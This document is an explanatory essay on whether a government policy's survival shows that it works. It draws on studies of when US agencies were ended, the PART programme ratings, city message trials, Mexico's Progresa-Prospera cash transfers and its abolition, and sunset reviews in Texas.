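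Path dependence makes a policy's age weaker evidence that it works. In the earlier example, surviving reconsideration by five governments raised the probability that a policy worked from 50 to 99 per cent. Suppose instead that repeal becomes harder as people adapt. The first government repeals 30 per cent of effective policies and 70 per cent of ineffective ones, as before, but each later government's chance of repealing either kind is half the previous government's. Surviving all five then raises the probability only to 79 per cent.

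## Whether governments keep what works and end what fails

Of the five explanations, only learning from results would make a policy's survival evidence that it works. Some researchers have looked for such learning in the ages at which agencies end. Politicians need time to learn, so the delay should show up in the hazard rate, which is the chance that an agency will end at a given age if it has lasted that long. Others have compared measured results with what governments then did about them. Both kinds of research suggest that governments learn something from results, but that politics, money and existing routine usually matter more.

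### Learning from rare failures

The economist Anthony Downs wrote in 1967 that "the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die". He reasoned that an agency's ties with the people it serves grow stronger over time. If so, an agency's risk of being shut down is highest just after its creation and falls from then on, whether or not it does its job well.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) proposed instead, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, that politicians end agencies only after learning about them. In their model, a politician who creates an agency knows how much trouble the average agency causes but must learn from experience how much this one will cause. An agency can cause trouble by failing at a task it was trying to do well, or by defecting, which means acting against the politician's wishes. Both kinds of event are rare and occur at random, as a Poisson process, at a rate that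 differs from one agency to the next.

Closing an agency is expensive and practically irreversible, so the politician has a reason to wait for more information. The best rule is to add up the losses that the agency has caused, subtract what an average agency would have caused by the same age, and close the agency when the difference passes a threshold. Leaving aside a constant for the starting point, the difference is:

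S(t) = Z(t) − λt

Z(t) is the agency's total losses by age t, and λ is the average agency's loss per year. The threshold exceeds the cost of closing the agency because it also includes the value of waiting to learn more.

Suppose the average agency causes losses of 2 million dollars a year. Closing the lead-paint inspectorate would cost 15 million, and waiting is worth another 3 million, so the threshold for closing it is 18 million. The inspectorate has scandals in its second, third and fifth years, each costing 10 million.

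| Year | Inspectorate's total losses (millions) | Average agency's total losses (millions) | Difference (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 | 20 |

The politician closes the inspectorate in the fifth year. An agency with no scandals would have a difference of −10 million by then and would be in little danger of closure.

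In this model the hazard rate starts at zero, because no new agency has had time to build up a bad record. It rises as the worst agencies fail repeatedly. Later it falls, because most of the bad agencies are gone and the remaining agencies rarely cause trouble.

### The ages at which American agencies ended

Carpenter and Lewis tested the two predictions on 398 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 227 had ended by the close of 1997. They started from Lewis's earlier data but left out agencies that were meant to be temporary. In the raw data, the hazard rate rose to a peak at about five years and then fell unevenly. It peaked again at 28 years, but few agencies had lasted that long, so the second peak may be due to chance.

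The peak is hard to date precisely. Carpenter and Lewis estimated that it comes between five and twelve years, after allowing for party control, war, unemployment and the agencies' legal form. Their abstract gives five years and their conclusion twelve.

The early rise in risk matters most, because Downs's hypothesis rules it out. In a model that estimated the risk separately for each year of age, an agency in its fifth year had about twice the odds of ending as one in its first year. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10 per cent of the time, so the result is only marginally significant. Other models supported a rise and fall more clearly, but they allowed the risk to follow only a limited range of shapes. The evidence that the risk falls after the early years is stronger, but both theories predict that fall.

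Carpenter and Lewis also concede that the same curve could arise without any learning. The politicians who create an agency protect it at first, and it becomes more vulnerable as they lose power. Meanwhile it wins new supporters, as Downs described, and eventually becomes safer again. Carpenter and Lewis still found the curve after allowing for a hostile president or a change of party in the House of Representatives, which counts somewhat against this explanation. But party labels are a crude measure of who supports an agency, and Carpenter and Lewis accept that the age pattern alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

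A more direct test would be whether agencies end soon after visible failures. The model predicts this, but Carpenter and Lewis did not test it, because they would have needed data on scandals, hearings and press reports. Individual cases give mixed evidence. Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989, after many of the lenders it regulated collapsed in the savings and loan crisis. In 1995 a new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science. The previous Democratic majority had tolerated the office's move into subjects such as health care, but many Republicans resented it.

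Even if the learning model is right, an agency may survive the years when it is most at risk by obeying politicians rather than by working well. For example, inspectors who found lead in a political donor's flats might count as defecting, even though they were doing their job.

The study's other main finding is that agencies were less likely to end when the budget deficit was large, although politicians often justify closures as a way to save money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the short-term cost of closing an agency, which can include spending to win over its supporters. The finding weakened, and in one model lost statistical significance, when they controlled for the number of new agencies created each year.

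### The Program Assessment Rating Tool

An agency's age is only indirect evidence of what politicians knew about it. From 2002, George W. Bush's administration graded almost every federal programme, which gave researchers more useful evidence. Examiners at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, assigned the grades using a questionnaire called the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART). They graded about a fifth of programmes each year and had graded more than 1,000 by 2007.

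The questionnaire had 25 basic questions, with extra ones for particular kinds of programme. Most took a yes or no answer. The examiners worked out a score from 0 to 100 for each of four sections and then combined them:

- purpose and design, 20 per cent of the total
- strategic planning, 10 per cent
- management, 20 per cent
- results, 50 per cent.

Suppose the lead-paint inspectorate scored 100 for purpose, 80 for planning, 90 for management and 40 for results. Its weighted total would be 20 + 8 + 18 + 20 = 66. According to *Performance Improvement Initiative*, a chapter of the administration's 2009 budget, a total of 85 or more meant "effective", 70 to 84 "moderately effective", 50 to 69 "adequate" and anything lower "ineffective". The inspectorate would therefore be rated "adequate". A programme with full marks in the first three sections and none for results would total 50 and get the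 same rating, provided that it had acceptable measures.

A programme that lacked acceptable measures, or data from them, generally received a fifth rating, "results not demonstrated", whatever its score. About half of the first 234 programmes assessed received this rating. They may have been working, but neither OMB nor anyone relying on its assessment could tell.

Survival is weaker evidence that a policy works when the government lacks usable results for some of its policies, even if it reconsiders all of them. In the earlier model, a government that reconsidered every policy kept 70 per cent of the effective ones and 30 per cent of the ineffective ones. Suppose it has usable results for only half of its policies and repeals half of the others at random. Then 60 per cent of effective policies and 40 per cent of ineffective ones survive, and survival raises the probability that a policy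 works from 50 to 60 per cent, compared with 70 per cent in the earlier model.

### Scores and budget proposals

A president could grade favoured programmes generously and also give them more money. Programmes with high scores would then have large budgets even if nobody had used the scores to set them. In *Assessing Performance Budgeting at OMB*, Gilmour and Lewis (2005) tried to separate the effect of the scores from this favouritism. They compared scores with the president's proposed budget for 2005, allowing for each programme's previous budget growth, whether its department was one that Republicans tended to dislike, and which party had controlled the government when the programme began.

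Proposed budgets grew by 4 to 5 percentage points more, on average, for programmes that scored 10 points higher. OMB had now graded the first 234 programmes in two successive years, which allowed a further check, because a programme's score could change in a year while its political character stayed nearly the same. A 10-point rise in the score again went with 4 to 5 percentage points more budget growth. This is fairly good evidence that the scores themselves had some influence on proposed budgets. But OMB regraded only some programmes, mostly at their own request, so those whose scores changed were not a random group.

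The effect was less clear in the previous year's budget. Gilmour and Lewis report that any separate effect of the scores was hard to detect once their analysis accounted for the possibility that politics influenced the scores as well as the budgets.

The proposals also depended less on results than the system's weights implied. Gilmour and Lewis analysed the four section scores separately for programmes that OMB first graded for the 2004 budget and for those it added for 2005. In the first group, a purpose score 10 points higher was associated with about 3.3 points of extra budget growth, and a results score 10 points higher with 2.4. In the second, the figures were 5.8 for purpose and roughly zero for results. The purpose score reflected, for example, whether the programme had a clear aim and whether it duplicated another. A well-written plan could therefore help a programme's budget more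 than good outcomes did.

In the first group, the link between scores and growth was also stronger for small programmes. A 10-point higher score went with about 13 points of extra growth for programmes costing less than 75 million dollars, but less than 1 point for those costing more than 500 million. The difference between small and large programmes was less clear in the second group. Gilmour and Lewis suggest that large programmes have constituencies that make them hard to cut.

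Considerations other than a programme's score could matter a great deal. Compensation for disabled veterans and a programme that helped states pay for jailing illegal immigrants both scored 15 out of 100, but the president proposed 16 per cent more money for the first and no money for the second.

Giving more money to a failing programme can be sensible. If a programme misses most of the lead because it has only three inspectors, a government that wants to prevent poisoning should hire more. The administration's guidance accepted that a poor rating might justify more funding. A weak link between scores and budgets therefore doesn't prove that officials ignored the scores, but it does make continued funding poor evidence that a programme works.

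### Terminations proposed and achieved

A president can propose to end a programme, but Congress decides whether to keep funding it. The Bush administration cited performance to justify large cuts, some of 100 per cent, but few programmes ended. *Performance Improvement Initiative* reports that in 2008 the government terminated seven low-performing programmes, saving 156 million dollars, and reduced six others, saving 1.12 billion. The seven were fewer than 1 per cent of the programmes that OMB had graded, and the administration described 2008 as a better year than earlier ones. The chapter does not say how many terminations the president had requested, so the share that Congress accepted can't be calculated from its figures.

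Programmes with the worst rating usually kept their funding. *How Credible Is the Evidence, and Does It Matter?* (Heinrich, 2011) notes that OMB listed 26 programmes as ineffective in 2009 and only two had lost their funding.

Many people in Congress paid little attention to the scores. Gilmour and Lewis report that at one hearing a long-serving member of the appropriations staff admitted not knowing what PART was. Senator Wayne Allard did use the ratings in a debate on the 2008 budget for labour, health and education, but he proposed cutting programmes rated ineffective by 10 per cent, not ending them. Senator Tom Harkin objected that the ratings also reflected whether Congress had designed a programme clearly and whether an agency managed it well. A programme could therefore get a low rating even if it worked.

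### The quality of the evidence

Legislators may have had good reason to distrust the scores. Heinrich examined the evidence behind the scores of 95 Department of Health and Human Services programmes assessed between 2002 and 2007. Only 9 per cent offered evidence from outside the programme on progress towards their long-term goals, and only 7 per cent on progress towards their annual goals. About half gave no evidence of how they compared with similar programmes. When examiners asked about independent evaluations, more than half cited outside evidence, but 46 per cent of the 95 programmes gave only descriptive evidence on that question, with no figures.

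The examiners did take the quality of evidence into account. The average score for results was about 42 out of 100. In Heinrich's simplest model, a programme lost about 17 points for each of the five results questions on which it gave no evidence. The loss was about 7 points per question after she allowed for the type of programme and the characteristics of the agency.

Programmes with better evidence did not clearly gain more funding. Heinrich compared each programme's funding in the year before its assessment with its funding in 2008, and found no clear relationship between the change and the programme's total score, its results score or the rigour of its evidence. Funding did vary substantially, with about a third of the programmes gaining or losing at least 10 per cent. The best predictors of the change were features of the agency, above all its political prominence in Congress.

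Heinrich measured the money programmes received, while Gilmour and Lewis measured what the president requested, so the two findings are compatible. The scores could have influenced the White House but had much less effect in Congress. However, Heinrich studied only one department, and her estimates are too imprecise to exclude a modest effect. Blanchard, who used several years of data from across the government, found that programmes with better results scores received more money from Congress, especially in 2006. But Stalebrink and Frisco examined nearly 7,000 congressional hearing reports from 2003 to 2008 and concluded that members rarely used PART information in deciding budgets.

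By 2007 the share of programmes rated "results not demonstrated" had fallen from half to 19 per cent, and the share rated "effective" had risen from 6 to 18 per cent. Programmes may have become better at measuring and achieving results. Heinrich mentions two other possibilities, that programmes had learned how to satisfy the examiners or that OMB had relaxed its standards.

PART, a Republican instrument, won an award from Harvard in 2005 but did not survive the next change of party. After Barack Obama took office in 2009, his Democratic administration replaced it with a smaller set of priority goals for each agency and larger budgets for evaluation. The new administration still aimed to fund programmes with strong evidence behind them, which had been much of PART's purpose.

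### Cities that tested their own letters

It is hard to tell from the PART studies whether people were indifferent to results or doubted the scores. This is easier to tell from a study of American cities, because the cities had reliable results from their own experiments. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes in how they communicate.

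In a typical trial, a city sent a new version of a letter or email to a random group of residents and the old version, or nothing, to another group. The new version might explain more simply how to pay a traffic fine, and the city then compared the share of each group that had paid. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted by 1.9 percentage points, from about 15 per cent.

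Conditions for learning were unusually good because the changes were cheap, city staff had helped to design them, and lawyers and managers had already approved them. From March 2021, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department involved whether it had used the new message after the trial. Departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27 per cent.

| | Share of trials after which the city used the message |
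|---|---|
| Message did worse than the alternative | 25% |
| Message did better, but not by a statistically significant margin | 25% |
| Message did significantly better | 30% |
| City had not sent a similar message before the trial | 12% |
| City was already sending a similar message | 67% |

Cities were hardly more likely to adopt a message that had clearly worked than one that had done worse than the alternative. The size of the effect may have mattered more. Cities adopted 38 per cent of the messages with effects in the top third and 17 per cent of those in the bottom third, but there were so few trials that this difference could be due to chance.

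Whether a city had already been sending a message made far more difference. A city that already sent a monthly reminder only had to change the wording, while one that had created the reminder for the trial had to find staff and set up a process to keep sending it. DellaVigna and colleagues call this organisational inertia. They asked 118 people, mostly researchers, to predict the results, and the average prediction was a gap of 11 percentage points between existing and new messages, compared with an actual gap of 55 points.

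Departments that already sent messages might have been better run. That explanation is less likely because DellaVigna and colleagues found the same gap when they compared trials within one city, and also for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. These checks can't exclude every difference between departments, though. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Of 15 city contacts who mentioned the results years later, 14 remembered them correctly. When the researchers asked city officials what would help them adopt successful messages, support from senior decision-makers ranked near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

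The cities continued only some of the effective messages, so they got about a third of the improvement they could have had, assuming the effects lasted. Reminder letters are minor, and a government might weigh evidence more carefully before ending a pension. But larger policies also face opposition, which the city trials mostly avoided.

### States that learned from other states' failures

State welfare policy provides stronger evidence of learning. In 1996 Congress replaced the main federal programme of cash aid for poor families and gave states more freedom to set their own rules for moving recipients into work. In *Failures*, Volden (2016) studied which of these rules the 50 states abandoned between 1997 and 2002.

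Volden compared states in pairs. If governments learn from failure, a state with a job-search rule should become more likely to drop it when another state with the same rule does badly at moving people into work. Volden judged failure by employment among welfare recipients, the number of people on welfare and the overall poverty rate. When a policy failed in one state of a pair, the other was much more likely to abandon it.

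This effect was stronger when the two states were ideologically similar and when the state that might learn had a more professional legislature, which usually means longer sessions, better pay and more staff. In the Batten School's *New Research Confirms States’ Likelihood to Learn From One Another’s Failures*, Volden says more strongly that states learn from each other's failures "only if they have highly professional state legislatures".

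The finding shows that governments sometimes end policies because of bad results, even results from elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that they end the right ones. Poverty and employment also depend on the economy, so a state could drop a good rule because a recession had made it look bad in a neighbouring state. The rules were also new, so few people had built their plans around them, and legislators were watching the results closely.

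### How strong the link is

Of the 26 programmes that OMB listed as ineffective in 2009, 24 (92 per cent) still had funding. Even if every effective programme kept its funding, continued funding would be only 1.08 times as likely for an effective programme as for an ineffective one. That likelihood ratio would raise the probability that a programme works from 50 per cent to at most 52 per cent. Both figures could be higher if the list left out failed programmes that had already ended.

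For the city trials, the ratio depends on what counts as working. Cities adopted 30 per cent of messages with clear benefits and 25 per cent of the rest, a ratio of 1.2, so adoption raises the probability that a message works from 50 to 55 per cent. Comparing messages in the top and bottom thirds for effect size gives a ratio of about 2.2 and a probability of 69 per cent, but that comparison is statistically uncertain. Comparing existing messages with new ones gives a ratio of about 5.7. A city's continued use of a message is therefore much stronger evidence that the city used to send something similar than that the message works.

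The city figures probably overstate the link for ordinary policies, because a city had to act to keep using a new message, while a statute or regulation continues by default. None of these studies isolates the decisions of a rival government, and learning may be harder after a change of party because people who know the results leave. Cities adopted 33 per cent of messages when a staff member from the trial still worked there, compared with 19 per cent when none did. Strong evidence does not guarantee survival. Mexico's cash transfers to poor families had unusually good evaluations and lasted through two rival governments, but ended under a third.

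The link between a policy's survival and whether it works is probably strongest when the policy is new, its outcomes are easy to see, and the legislature has the staff to study them. It is probably weakest for a large, established programme that nobody has measured well, though supporters of such a programme are especially likely to cite its age.

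## An evaluated programme that survived two rivals and fell to a third

From 1997 to 2019 Mexico paid cash to poor families who sent their children to school and attended health check-ups. Twice a rival party took over the government and kept the programme, but a third rival abolished it. Researchers had measured the programme's effects in a randomised trial, so those effects can be compared with each government's decision.

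### The programme and its trial

The programme began as Progresa under President Ernesto Zedillo of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI). It became Oportunidades in 2002 and Prospera in 2014. It covered 300,000 families in its first year, according to Brookings' *Introduction* (2006) to a book by Santiago Levy, the programme's main architect. By the end of 2005, the programme reached 5 million families, almost a quarter of the population.

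The money went to mothers, and the school grants rose as children got older. *Progresa-Oportunidades-Prospera* (Ordóñez-Barba and Silva-Hernández, 2019) reports that in 1999 a family received 75 pesos a month for a child in the third year of primary school, and 245 for a boy or 285 for a girl in the third year of middle school.

*Policy-Oriented Research Impact Assessment (PORIA) Case Study* (Behrman 2007) describes the trial, which covered 506 rural communities. Families in 320 of them could join from 1998, while those in the other 186 had to wait until 2000. Because the communities were assigned at random, the second group showed what would have happened without the programme. Surveys tracked schooling, work, health and spending in more than 24,000 households across both groups. The government hired the International Food Policy Research Institute, a research organisation in Washington,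 to analyse the results, and Levy later said that the institute was free to publish whatever it found.

*Rolling Back Progresa* (Marquez-Padilla, Parker and Vogl, 2025) summarises the findings on school and work. The programme raised the share of boys who went on from primary to middle school by 5 to 6 percentage points, and the share of girls by 7 to 9. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the share working outside the home fell by 3 to 5 points for boys and 2 for girls. *From Progresa to Prospera* (Alfred, 2020) reports that children also fell ill nearly 23 per cent less often. The evaluators reported failures too, such as persistent problems in distributing food supplements to young children.

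### The change of party in 2000

In July 2000 Vicente Fox of the National Action Party won the presidency, which the PRI had held for more than 70 years. Lustig (2011), in *Scholars Who Became Practitioners*, recalls that Mexican anti-poverty programmes tended to disappear with the president who started them, even when the next president came from the same party. Fox's social development minister, Josefina Vázquez Mota, was sceptical of Progresa, and there were strong rumours that she would replace it.

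Fox kept the programme, including its payments, conditions and evaluations. His government renamed it, extended it to more towns and cities, and added grants for high school. Coverage grew from 2.5 million families in 2000 to 4.2 million in 2002.

Levy credits officials of the outgoing government, who showed the first trial results to Fox and his team between the election and the December inauguration, and international lenders, who then gave Fox an independent, favourable opinion of the programme. When Behrman asked people who had been involved, 25 of the 33 who answered said the evaluation had helped the programme last and grow after the change of party.

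All these witnesses had reasons to think the evaluation important. Levy designed the programme, Lustig helped to arrange the evaluation, and many of Behrman's interviewees had worked on one or the other. Behrman discloses that he was on the evaluation team. The evaluation's influence is easier to trace in the decision about high school. In 2000 one of the evaluators recommended that the grants continue through high school and depend on pupils' performance. The government added three years of high school grants from 2001, but did not tie them to performance. Officials had evidently read the research and used part of it.

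### The change of party in 2012

The PRI returned to power in 2012 under Enrique Peña Nieto, who kept Oportunidades for almost two years before replacing it with Prospera in September 2014. The decree, *Decreto por el que se crea la Coordinación Nacional de PROSPERA* (Diario Oficial, 2014), repealed the decrees behind the two earlier versions, transferred Oportunidades' staff, equipment and budget to Prospera, and kept the old rules in force until new ones were ready. Families went on receiving much the same payments.

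Prospera's main addition was a promise to connect poor families with jobs, training and credit. Ordóñez-Barba and Silva-Hernández report that the federal auditor found the government had set aside no money for this. In 2015 only 0.03 per cent of working-age beneficiaries joined a training or employment programme.

There is less evidence that research influenced this decision than that it influenced the one in 2000. The decree mentions the programme's positive results for young people's education and health, but says these were not enough to make families less vulnerable. It also cites the national evaluation council, which had found that the programme reached poor rural households but that these households lacked help to earn more. Peña Nieto's officials therefore knew of the research. But governments write preambles to justify what they have already decided, and no published account shows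 that anyone seriously considered ending the payments.

### Abolition in 2019

Andrés Manuel López Obrador, a left-wing politician who belonged to neither of those parties, took office in December 2018. He had denied rumours that he would end Prospera. In February 2019 the government announced in the official gazette that a new education grant, Becas Benito Juárez, would replace Prospera.

Americas Quarterly's *What AMLO’s Anti-Poverty Overhaul Says About His Government* reports the government's reasons. López Obrador pointed to the official poverty rate, which had stayed at around 45 per cent for a decade while the programme grew. Leticia Ánimas, who ran the new grant, said the compulsory clinic visits and health talks were a burden on women, made employers reluctant to hire them and exposed them to extortion. The government also accused its predecessors of using the programme for political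 gain. Asked for evidence, Ánimas cited an official study that found limited differences in overall health between families with and without the payments. The same study found some benefits for nutrition and food security.

The poverty rate is a poor test of the programme because it also depends on wages, prices and growth. By one estimate that Ordóñez-Barba and Silva-Hernández cite, the payments reduced poverty by barely 1 per cent and extreme poverty by 2.4 per cent. Those are small effects, but the programme's larger aim was to give children more schooling and better health. Experts told Americas Quarterly that individual cases of political abuse had probably occurred but that nobody had shown a systematic pattern.

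Some independent critics also thought the programme flawed. Kidd (2019), in *The demise of Mexico's Prospera programme*, calculated that 55 per cent of the families it was meant for received nothing in 2016. Alfred cites a different estimate, 24 per cent. Kidd also objected that officials seldom rechecked who qualified and that meeting the conditions took up women's time. Ordóñez-Barba and Silva-Hernández add that better-educated beneficiaries had not found notably better jobs, partly because rural areas had few of them. The programme could have had all these faults and still kept children in school.

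The new grant did not correct the failure to reach the poor. It paid a flat 800 pesos a month to each family with a child in primary or middle school, and the same amount to every high school student, poor or not. Nobody monitored attendance any more, and nothing replaced the health payments. Marquez-Padilla and colleagues found that total spending stayed similar but benefits in the poorest quarter of localities fell by 65 per cent. Many families received nothing in the first half of 2019.

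### Why it survived twice and then fell

Evidence is only one of several possible explanations for the programme's survival in 2000 and 2012. Alfred mentions the view that each ministry had a stake in it, since it worked through schools and clinics as well as the social development ministry. It also had millions of beneficiaries and the support of international lenders. The Inter-American Development Bank approved a 1 billion dollar loan in January 2002, and the World Bank (2014) lent 350 million when Prospera began.

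By 2018 all these protections were at least as strong as in 2000. Seven ministries sat on Prospera's council, more than 6 million families received money, and Mexico would be repaying a World Bank loan for the programme until 2021. There was also far more research on it. None of this saved the programme, so none of it guarantees survival, although each may have helped earlier.

Kidd argues that the beneficiaries had too little power to defend the programme, while most other Mexicans paid for it and got nothing from it. American pensioners, by contrast, had protected Social Security. López Obrador was also popular enough to withstand opposition. One poll put his approval at 86 per cent, and his predecessor had left office with ratings in the 20s, amid accusations of irregularities in Prospera.

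The wish for credit doesn't explain why López Obrador treated the programme differently from Fox and Peña Nieto, because it fits all three presidents' decisions. Fox and Peña Nieto could take credit for the programme by renaming it, without the trouble of building something else, which made abolition less attractive. López Obrador also introduced a new name, but he changed who received the money as well.

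The new governments' own views probably mattered more. Fox's government wanted to reduce poverty by similar means and appointed a former development bank researcher as a deputy minister. López Obrador's rejected the method, including the conditions and the selection of poor families, and evidence of higher enrolment did not address those objections. In a partly similar case, Bangladesh replaced its Food for Education programme with cash payments in 2003, after a change of government, although that programme also had favourable evaluations from the Washington institute. Three decisions in Mexico are too few to separate these influences.

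### What happened when the payments stopped

Marquez-Padilla and colleagues used the abolition to test whether the programme had still been working. Their method, difference-in-differences, compared the change in enrolment in places with many beneficiaries with the change in places with few. If they had only compared enrolment before and after, something else could have caused the difference. If they had only compared the two groups of places, the results would have been skewed because places with many beneficiaries were poorer and already had lower enrolment.

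Suppose enrolment falls from 65 to 55 per cent in a town where every family received payments until they ended, and rises from 80 to 82 per cent in a town where no family received them. The estimated effect of losing the payments is the first town's change minus the second's, or −10 − 2 = −12 points. Subtracting removes the starting gap between the towns and anything that affected both equally. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that enrolment in both towns would have changed by the same amount if the payments had continued.

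Real localities had anything from no beneficiaries to almost universal coverage, so the study used each locality's share of households in Prospera in 2017, here called *P*. It estimated:

enrolment = *αP* + *γP* × (2018–19) + *βP* × (2019–20) + state and quarter effects + error

Each bracket equals 1 in that school year and 0 otherwise. *αP* captures the usual gap between places with many and few beneficiaries, and *γ* captures any change during the year of the election and the abolition. The state and quarter effects limit the comparison to places in the same state at the same time. The main result is *β*, the change in the first full school year after the payments stopped. If *β* is −0.12, enrolment fell by 12 points where every household had been in Prospera and by 6 points where half had.

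The data came from a quarterly government survey of about 127,000 households, from 2014 until just before the pandemic closed schools in March 2020. The study left out cities of more than 100,000 people, which had few beneficiaries.

| Group | Estimated change in enrolment where all households had been in Prospera | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 15–17 | −12.3 points | Strong |
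| Girls aged 15–17 | −5.4 points | Suggestive; could be chance |
| Boys aged 12–14 | −6.1 points | Weak; disappears in some versions |
| Boys aged 6–11 | −1.9 points | Weak; disappears in some versions |

About 73 per cent of boys aged 15 to 17 were enrolled overall, so a fall of 12.3 points is large. The fall was 18 points for boys in households whose head had no more than primary education. Employment among boys aged 15 to 17 rose by about 8 points, from an average of 35 per cent, and they worked 4.7 more hours a week. The share who neither studied nor worked did not rise.

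The result for older boys held up well. In the four years before the election, enrolment had moved in parallel in places with many and few beneficiaries. Every alternative version of the analysis gave a fall of at least 10 points, and allowing for the new grant reduced the estimate only to 10.9. But the data cover just two school terms after the summer when most dropouts leave, so they can't show how many boys later returned. The long-term loss of earnings is less certain. In Mexico, men who finish high school don't earn clearly more than dropouts until their early forties, and that comparison doesn't prove schooling caused the difference. Susan Parker, one of the researchers, had publicly criticised the abolition in 2019, although the study relies on official data.

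The programme was still keeping boys in school when the government ended it. Anyone who judged it only by its political fate would have concluded that it worked in 2000 and 2012 and, wrongly, that it had stopped working by 2019.

### Repeal as a source of evidence

When a programme runs everywhere for twenty years, researchers have little to compare it with. The original trial ended in 2000, before the high school grants existed, and its main effects were on middle school. By 2019 most children of middle school age were enrolled anyway, and the effect had moved to high school. Researchers could see this because the abolition suddenly took money from some places and hardly any from others.

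Removing a policy can have a larger or smaller effect than introducing it did. Removal may do less harm than the policy did good if families keep the habit of sending children to school or have saved enough to manage, but the loss may be worse if they have come to rely on the payments. The Mexican study measures what happened when families lost the money, which may therefore differ from what would have happened if they had never had it.

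Repeal also produces evidence only if the records survive. Prospera's websites disappeared, including the one for researchers, and Marquez-Padilla and colleagues had to make repeated public records requests to find out where the beneficiaries had lived. The household survey continued, but after the pandemic its public files no longer identified localities, so researchers can't use the same method to follow these boys any further. In 2019 Parker said the normal course would have been to try removing the conditions in a pilot first. A pilot could have shown the effect on enrolment before the change went nationwide, instead of six years afterwards.

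## Sunset clauses and other forced decisions to keep a policy

A sunset clause ends a law or an agency on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. The date creates a reconsideration point, a time when a government must decide whether to keep a policy. Renewal should be better evidence that a policy works than survival alone, because a policy with no end date can survive through neglect.

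### Reversing the default

If a legislature does nothing, a permanent law continues and a temporary one ends. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) describes this default as the only formal difference between them. The difference is important because the veto points that make it harder to repeal a permanent law also make it harder to renew a temporary one.

Suppose repealing the lead-paint act would take a new government 5 units of political effort, and renewing it would take 3. If the act is permanent, it survives unless it does the government more than 5 units of harm. If it has a sunset clause, it survives only if it is worth more than 3 units to the government. An act that does 4 units of harm would therefore last if it were permanent but end if it had a sunset clause. The same is true of an act worth 2 units, so a drawback of sunset clauses is that they can end useful policies that nobody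 makes the effort to renew.

Renewal can be strong evidence that a policy works if legislators judge well. For example, if they renew 50 per cent of effective policies and 15 per cent of ineffective ones, a policy with a 50 per cent chance of working before the decision has a 77 per cent chance once it is renewed.

The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. In the *Federalist Papers*, Alexander Hamilton argued that this would force Congress to debate the army and vote on it in public, and that the opposition party would draw attention to any abuse. Gersen points out that legislators might be more willing to pass a temporary law and then examine it less closely when they renew it. The legal scholar Kysar (2011) argues that sunset clauses tend not to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

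### A sunset review in Texas

Texas has put most of its state agencies under sunset clauses since 1977. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews them, and the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. The agency submits a report on its own work, with performance data and any problems it has noticed.
2. The commission's staff study the agency, take confidential comments from the public and publish their recommendations.
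3. The commission holds a public hearing and votes at a later meeting on what to recommend.
4. The Legislature considers a bill based on the recommendations. If the bill becomes law, the agency usually continues for another 12 years. If no such bill passes, the agency has up to a year to close.

The staff must assess how well the agency has achieved its goals. They also assess whether it duplicates other agencies' work, whether it handles complaints promptly, and whether closing it would cost Texas federal money. An agency can therefore survive a thorough review for reasons that have little to do with its results.

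The commission counts 603 agencies and programmes reviewed since 1977. Texas abolished 42 of them (7 per cent) and consolidated another 54 (9 per cent). Because 93 per cent escaped abolition, surviving a review is by itself weak evidence that an agency or programme works. If half of those reviewed were effective, a survivor would have at most about a 54 per cent chance of being effective.

The law protects some of the bodies under review, such as river authorities, from abolition, so the abolition rate is higher among agencies that can be abolished than among all those reviewed. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission, nine of the 12 bodies it reviewed in 2024–25 were exempt. The Legislature abolished one of the other three. But Republicans have controlled both chambers since 2003, so recent renewals in Texas are not decisions by a rival government.

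Reviews change agencies far more often than they end them. Since 2001 the Legislature has passed 80 per cent of the changes in law the commission recommended. In 2018–19, for example, the commission found that Texas still regulated alcohol under laws largely unchanged since 1935, and the state then cut its licence and permit types from 75 to 36. Those laws had lasted for about 40 years after sunset reviews began, so regular reviews of an agency don't guarantee that anyone closely examines the laws it enforces.

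The Mercatus Center found that in several other states, most of the agencies and statutes under review also continued, many with modifications. It concluded that legislatures mainly use the reviews to bargain with agencies. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi, whom Gersen quotes, thought early sunset laws had ended only trivial regulations that would probably have gone anyway. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* is more favourable to these laws, but concludes that they work best when expiry is a credible threat and legislators don't renew out of habit.

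### When renewal becomes routine

A deadline forces a decision only if missing it has consequences. For many programmes, Congress first passes an authorisation of appropriations, which gives guidance on how much money the programme should get, often until a set date, and then provides the money through a separate appropriation. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) lists 1,447 authorisations that had expired before the 2026 financial year began. Congress still provided 494 billion dollars in 2026 for activities under 512 of them. The office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2024* reports 1,264 expired authorisations, 491 of them linked to 516 billion dollars.

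House and Senate rules can block an appropriation for a programme that lacks a current authorisation, but Congress has often waived these rules. Congress still votes on the money, so it has not ignored these programmes entirely. But the fact that a programme is still funded after its authorisation expires does not show that anyone reviewed its results.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act had a stricter deadline. It let US intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target, and they sometimes collected Americans' messages too. Congress enacted it in 2008 under George W. Bush. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) says every renewal since had set a new expiry date. Presidents of both parties accepted renewal. Brookings' *A key intelligence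 law expires in April* says Trump gave conflicting signals in his first term but did not block it, while the Biden administration supported it.

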